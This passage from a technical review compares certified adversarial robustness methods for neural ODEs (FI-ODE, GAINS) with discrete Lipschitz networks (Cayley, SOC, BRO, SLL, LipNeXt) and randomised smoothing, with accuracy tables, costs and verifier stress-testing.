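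Contraction beyond δ = −0.4 lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A smaller Lipschitz constant can't be the direct cause, since shrinking all the scores equally changes no predictions. The corrected flow may shrink useful directions too much. The loss may also contribute to the drop. With the linear layers' norms fixed, going from δ = 0 to δ = −2 reduces the largest guaranteed margin by a factor of 7.4, which affects cross-entropy training much like raising the temperature by the same factor. Retraining the δ = −2 network with a temperature 7.4 times lower would show how much of the 6.5-point drop in clean accuracy comes from the loss.

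Too little data is a separate problem. If the distance construction uses only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which fits those images perfectly but may do badly on new ones. A large gap between training and test accuracy would suggest this problem. The eight-layer damped Hamiltonian network had almost no such gap, so more data would hardly have helped it. Its lost accuracy comes from limits on what its restricted dynamics can represent or from the weights that training produced, and the experiment can't separate the two.

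## Certified accuracy compared with discrete networks

Zakwan and colleagues report no certified accuracy in their 2022 paper on damped Hamiltonian networks or their 2025 paper on contraction penalties. De Marinis and colleagues and Sherry and colleagues don't report any for their networks either. A comparison with discrete networks therefore has to use neural ODEs whose proofs don't depend on contraction. FI-ODE proves that the state can't leave the region of the correct class, and GAINS bounds every value the solver could compute.

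On MNIST, Huang and colleagues certified 95.8% of the test images with FI-ODE at an l2 radius of 0.1 and 81.7% at 0.2, with a clean accuracy of 99.4%. These radii are small, since a perturbation of l2 size 0.1 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by less than one grey level. At 0.2, the network kept 98.8% accuracy under attack, so it may be robust on up to 17% of the test images that it could not certify.

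FI-ODE did much better than a Lipschitz certificate for monotone equilibrium networks, a type of implicit network. That certificate covered 83.1% of the images at 0.1 and 50.6% at 0.2. A method that needs more computation certified 99 images out of 100 at 0.1 for the same type of network, but it was too slow to run on the full test set.

### Making an adaptive solver verifiable

An adaptive solver is hard to verify because it chooses each step length from a continuous range. Over a set of perturbed images, it can follow infinitely many sequences of steps, and each sequence computes a slightly different function. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, solve this problem with a controlled adaptive solver, which can change the step length only by a fixed whole-number factor α. It estimates the error of each step relative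 to the tolerance, as Dopri5 does. For a solver of order p, it then applies one of three rules:

- If the error is at most α⁻ᵖ, accept the step and make the next one α times longer.
- If the error is between α⁻ᵖ and 1, accept the step and keep the same length.
- If the error is above 1, reject the step and try again with one α times shorter.

With α = 2 and p = 5, for example, the solver doubles the step length only when the error is at most 1/32, because doubling the length multiplies the error by about 32. The restricted solver needs at most α times as many steps as an ordinary adaptive solver, provided that the ordinary solver never changes its step length by more than a factor of α at once. The first step always has the average length from training, so an attacker can't influence its length.

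GAINS then follows every sequence of steps that a permitted perturbation could cause:

1. It encloses all the possible initial states in a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the state.
2. It runs a solver step on the whole box. This gives limits on the new state and on the error estimate.
3. If the error limits allow more than one decision, it follows each of them. Suppose that T = 1, α = 2 and the first step has length 1/2. If the error could be above or below 1, one branch moves on to time 1/2, and the other stays at time 0 with a step of 1/4.
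4. If two branches reach the same time with the same step length, it merges them into one box that contains both.
5. When every branch has reached T, it bounds the class scores. The image is certified if the correct class is certain to have the highest score.

The number of branches could grow exponentially with T if GAINS kept them separate. Merging them reduces the number of solver steps GAINS has to examine to order T² log² T.

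Box bounds can be very loose, especially for contracting dynamics. For example, an Euler step of length 0.1 for dz/dt = −z maps z to 0.9z. If z starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the width of its true range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18. But a box calculation treats the two terms in z − 0.1z as independent and gives a range of 0.79 to 1.01, which is 0.22 wide. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk to about a third of its original width, while the box has grown to 2.6 times its original width, and stronger contraction makes the box grow faster.

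GAINS avoids much of this looseness by also calculating linear bounds, which express each value in terms of the initial state and can recognise that z − 0.1z is 0.9z. When branches merge, it has to replace several linear upper bounds with one that lies above them all. The exact solution requires a check of every corner of the box, and a state with 512 entries has 2⁵¹² corners. Zeqiri and colleagues instead use the identity

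max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

and a standard linear bound for ReLU. For u₁ = z and u₂ = 1 − z, with z between 0 and 1, this gives the constant bound 1, which is the tightest possible. Certifying one image takes several hundred such merges. A commercial optimiser that checked only a sample of the corners took about 100,000 times as long per merge.

### What GAINS certifies

Zeqiri and colleagues trained networks with two convolutional layers and a neural ODE in three ways: on clean images, by adversarial training, and by certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table gives accuracy on the first 1,000 test images at an l-infinity limit of 0.15, averaged over three training runs.

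| Data and training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean images | 98.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2% | 88.3% | 0% |
| MNIST, certified at 0.11 | 95.5% | 84.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, certified at 0.22 | 91.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean images | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 80.9% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, certified at 0.11 | 75.1% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
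| Fashion-MNIST, certified at a larger limit | 71.5% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

At a limit of 0.1, the best certified accuracy was 89.0% on MNIST and 62.5% on Fashion-MNIST. At 0.2, it was 79.7% on MNIST.

The adversarially trained networks may be quite robust, but GAINS can't prove it for any image. Certified training makes the proof possible. In the fourth row, certified accuracy is only 3 points below accuracy under attack, so a better proof could add little. Certified training also lowers clean accuracy, by 7 points on MNIST and 17 on Fashion-MNIST at the larger training limits. Part of this loss may come from the box bounds used in training, which penalise any strong dynamics, including contracting ones.

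These results allow a rough comparison with FI-ODE. A perturbation with an l2 size of 0.2 can't change any pixel by more than 0.2, so GAINS's certificates at an l-infinity radius of 0.2 also hold at an l2 radius of 0.2. At that l2 radius, GAINS certifies at least 79.7% of its MNIST images, compared with 81.7% for FI-ODE. FI-ODE has a much higher clean accuracy, but GAINS's certificates also cover changes of 0.2 to every pixel at once, which have an l2 size of 5.6.

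Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver's choice of steps. At a limit of 0.1, they could change the sequence of steps for 98.9% of MNIST images on the ordinary network and for 65% to 73% on the networks with certified training. A proof about the exact solution, like FI-ODE's, would not cover this effect, whereas GAINS certifies the computation the solver performs, apart from rounding errors.

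### How discrete networks keep the Lipschitz constant at 1

Most certified discrete networks build every layer to be 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz however deep it is.

Orthogonal layers do this with weight matrices that preserve the length of every vector. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential exp(A) both turn any skew-symmetric matrix A into such a matrix. Convolutions are harder, because making the small filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. One solution uses the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The convolution preserves lengths if and only if all these matrices do. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) instead approximates the exponential by the first few terms of its power series. For a rotation by one radian, stopping at the fifth power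 stretches vectors by about 0.09%, which a certificate has to take into account.

The activation function matters too. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases all differences between negative values. Brau and colleagues describe GroupSort, an alternative that sorts the values within small groups and so preserves lengths.

Block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the matrix

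I − 2P, where P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

and θ is a trainable matrix with independent columns. P projects a vector onto the space spanned by those columns, so the layer reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I, and since P is symmetric, the layer is orthogonal. With θ = (1, 1), for example, it sends (3, 5) to (−5, −3). The formula is exact, so it needs no truncated series. For convolutions, BRO layers apply it at each frequency.

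In place of learned convolution filters, LipNeXt, a 2026 design by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts values to neighbouring positions, and rotates back with Rᵀ. All three operations preserve lengths, because R is orthogonal and the shift only rearranges values. The training algorithm updates R within the set of orthogonal matrices rather than deriving it from an unconstrained matrix, for example by multiplying R at each step by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix. The paper's title describes scaling this approach to models with billions of parameters.

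Semidefinite programming (SDP) deals with constraints that forbid a matrix from having negative eigenvalues. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, satisfies such a constraint by formula:

x_new = x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

D is a diagonal matrix, and its ith entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. To see why the layer is non-expansive, let e be the difference between two inputs and s the difference between their activations. The slope of σ is between 0 and 1, so sᵢ(θᵀe)ᵢ ≥ sᵢ² for every unit. Expanding the squared length of the new difference then gives

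‖e_new‖² ≤ ‖e‖² − 4sᵀD⁻¹(D − θᵀθ)D⁻¹s.

The last term can't increase the distance, because D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues. This follows from Gershgorin's theorem, since each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

Setting D to ‖θ‖² times the identity also satisfies the constraint and gives the convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues. SLL improves on CPL by giving each unit its own step length. Suppose θ has two orthogonal columns, with lengths 1 and 3. CPL divides by 9 for both units, so when the unit with the shorter column is active, the layer multiplies the state's component along that column by 0.78. SLL divides by 1 for that unit, which reflects the component and loses no information. SLL also doesn't need the power method, which can underestimate a norm if it stops too early.

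### CIFAR-10 at the same radius

FI-ODE and the discrete networks can be compared directly on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. In the table, the results for FI-ODE, its variants and the equilibrium network come from Huang and colleagues, and the rest come from Meunier and colleagues. Meunier and colleagues average each result over three training runs and report accuracy under attack only as curves.

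| Network | Type | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone equilibrium network | implicit | 66.7% | 50.5% | below 7.4% |
| FI-ODE without Lyapunov training | neural ODE | 69.1% | 56.9% | 16.8% |
| LyaNet with Lipschitz limits | neural ODE | 73.2% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| LyaNet with FI-ODE's sampling | neural ODE | 82.8% | 74.8% | 0% |
| FI-ODE | neural ODE | 78.3% | 67.5% | 42.3% |
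| Cayley | discrete, orthogonal | 74.6% | | 61.4% |
| SOC, 20 layers | discrete, orthogonal | 78.0% | | 62.7% |
| Convex potential, smallest | discrete, from an ODE | 75.6% | | 62.3% |
| Convex potential, largest | discrete, from an ODE | 78.5% | | 64.4% |

FI-ODE and the largest convex potential network have almost the same clean accuracy, but the discrete network's certified accuracy is 22 points higher. This doesn't show that the discrete network is 22 points more robust, because FI-ODE's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 42.3% to 67.5%, and might be above the 64.4% that Meunier and colleagues proved for their network. Much of the gap may come from the method of proof, since FI-ODE has to pass its test at every tied state on the boundary of the correct region, including states that no perturbed version of the image would reach.

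The variants of FI-ODE show that a network can be more accurate under attack yet have lower certified accuracy. Removing the Lipschitz limits raises accuracy under attack from 67.5% to 74.8% but reduces certified accuracy to zero. Keeping the limits but removing the special sampling lowers certified accuracy by only one point and clean accuracy by five points.

Certified accuracy falls quickly at larger radii. At a radius of 108/255, it is 33.0% for the largest convex potential network and 36.0% for an improved version of SOC, which has a different activation function and a training penalty that enlarges the certificates. On CIFAR-100, at 36/255, the convex potential network reaches 33.4% and the ordinary 20-layer SOC network reaches 34.4%.

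The discrete results in the table predate much of the recent progress, so they probably understate discrete networks' current lead. The BRO and LipNeXt results also benefit from training on images generated by diffusion models. Brau and colleagues report that such images have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, doubling the training set added about 5 points. A fair comparison between architectures therefore has to use the same training data. Brau and colleagues do not rank the designs by performance, because the best choice also depends on the available memory and computing power and on the target radius.

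### Randomised smoothing and adversarial training

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier without knowing anything about its layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and predicts the class that wins the most votes. If the winner and runner-up have probabilities p_A and p_B under this noise, the certified l2 radius is

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. The method would work on a neural ODE too, with or without contraction. But the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of votes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

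Adversarial training gives the best accuracy under attack but doesn't prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues put the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. This figure isn't directly comparable with the certified accuracies in the table.

### What a certificate costs

Discrete Lipschitz networks do most of their computation during training. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training set took 22 seconds for the smallest convex potential network, 163 for the largest, 31 for the Cayley network and 52 for the 20-layer SOC network. The full 200 passes take about 73 minutes for the smallest convex potential network and 9 hours for the largest, which gains only 2 points of certified accuracy.

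After training, a discrete network produces both a prediction and its certified radius in one run, but some designs make that run slower. Orthogonal layers that work in the frequency domain each need a Fourier transform and its inverse, and SOC has to recalculate its power series for each image. A convex potential network has to compute the norms of its weights only once.

Randomised smoothing does most of its computation at prediction time. If all the noisy copies agree on the class, the largest radius we can certify at 99.9% confidence is about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000, so a hundred times the computation roughly doubles the radius.

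Neural ODEs can make ordinary predictions with one run of the solver, but FI-ODE and GAINS need a separate calculation to certify them. For each image, FI-ODE has to repeat its boundary check, which can take minutes with CROWN, and GAINS has to follow all the possible solver steps. If a contractive neural ODE had fixed steps and known limits on its outer layers, a single run would both make and certify a prediction, as in a discrete network.

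Every certificate also depends on software, and rounding errors can invalidate even a Lipschitz certificate, which is a short calculation. Brau and colleagues recommend replacing the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's norm from above and so gives a valid bound even if it stops early. They also point out that LipNeXt saves computation by using low-precision numbers, which makes its guarantee depend on the arithmetic throughout training.

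General verifiers are much more complicated programs, and their errors are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer for most test networks. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building networks whose robustness they can prove by hand. One of their designs uses contraction. An initial block can stretch l-infinity distances by at most a known factor, and each later block multiplies them by at most λ, which is less than 1. If the initial factor is 2 and 20 blocks follow with λ = 0.9, an input change of 0.1 can change any feature by at most about 0.024. The output layer's margin is large enough that this can't change the predicted class. Using this framework, they found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

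### Does continuous time add anything?

Differential equations have helped researchers design discrete layers. Besides deriving the convex potential layer, Meunier and colleagues recovered two kinds of orthogonal layer from the rotation dx/dt = Ax. Its exact solution gives the exponential used in SOC, and the midpoint rule gives the Cayley transform. But the finished layers don't depend on the differential equation. The SLL proof above covers the convex potential layer using only algebra, and BRO's formula is an ordinary reflection.

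The best discrete layers also have properties that a flow lacks. The convex potential layer can fold the space, for example, and orthogonal layers preserve distances instead of shrinking them. Preserving distances helps certification because any shrinkage along the path from an image to the decision boundary reduces the margin, while the certificate still assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1. Meunier and colleagues suspect that their convex potential layers lose some certified accuracy this way, but their largest network still has a higher certified accuracy than either orthogonal network in the table.

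Sharing weights across time steps is a more practical advantage. Sherry and colleagues' non-expansive CIFAR-10 network has only 254,810 parameters. The largest convex potential network has 15 linear layers with 4,096 features each, and if their matrices are square, those layers alone have about 250 million weights. But the smaller network has some unconstrained layers, so we don't know how accurate it would be if the whole network had a Lipschitz limit. A discrete network can also reduce its parameter count in the same way, without a differential equation, by reusing a block several times.

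The strongest case for continuous time comes from data with irregular gaps. A neural ODE can run until the time of the next measurement, while a network with a fixed number of layers has no natural way to represent the length of the gap. Zeqiri and colleagues tested GAINS on PhysioNet, which contains 8,000 medical records, each covering up to 48 hours, with 35 measurements taken at irregular times. The network had to predict the last measurement without seeing the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. They counted a prediction as robust if no permitted change to the inputs could raise its error by more than 10% plus 0.01.

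With a 24-hour gap, certified training at a limit of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation for most measurements, raised the mean error only from 0.512 to 0.515. GAINS certified 68.0% of the predictions at that limit, compared with none for the ordinary network. With a 6-hour gap, the error rose more, from 0.474 to 0.511. Zeqiri and colleagues suggest that the bounds are looser in this case because the network has to process more input measurements before it makes a prediction. They compared neural ODEs only with one another, so a discrete model that takes the time gaps as an extra input might do as well.
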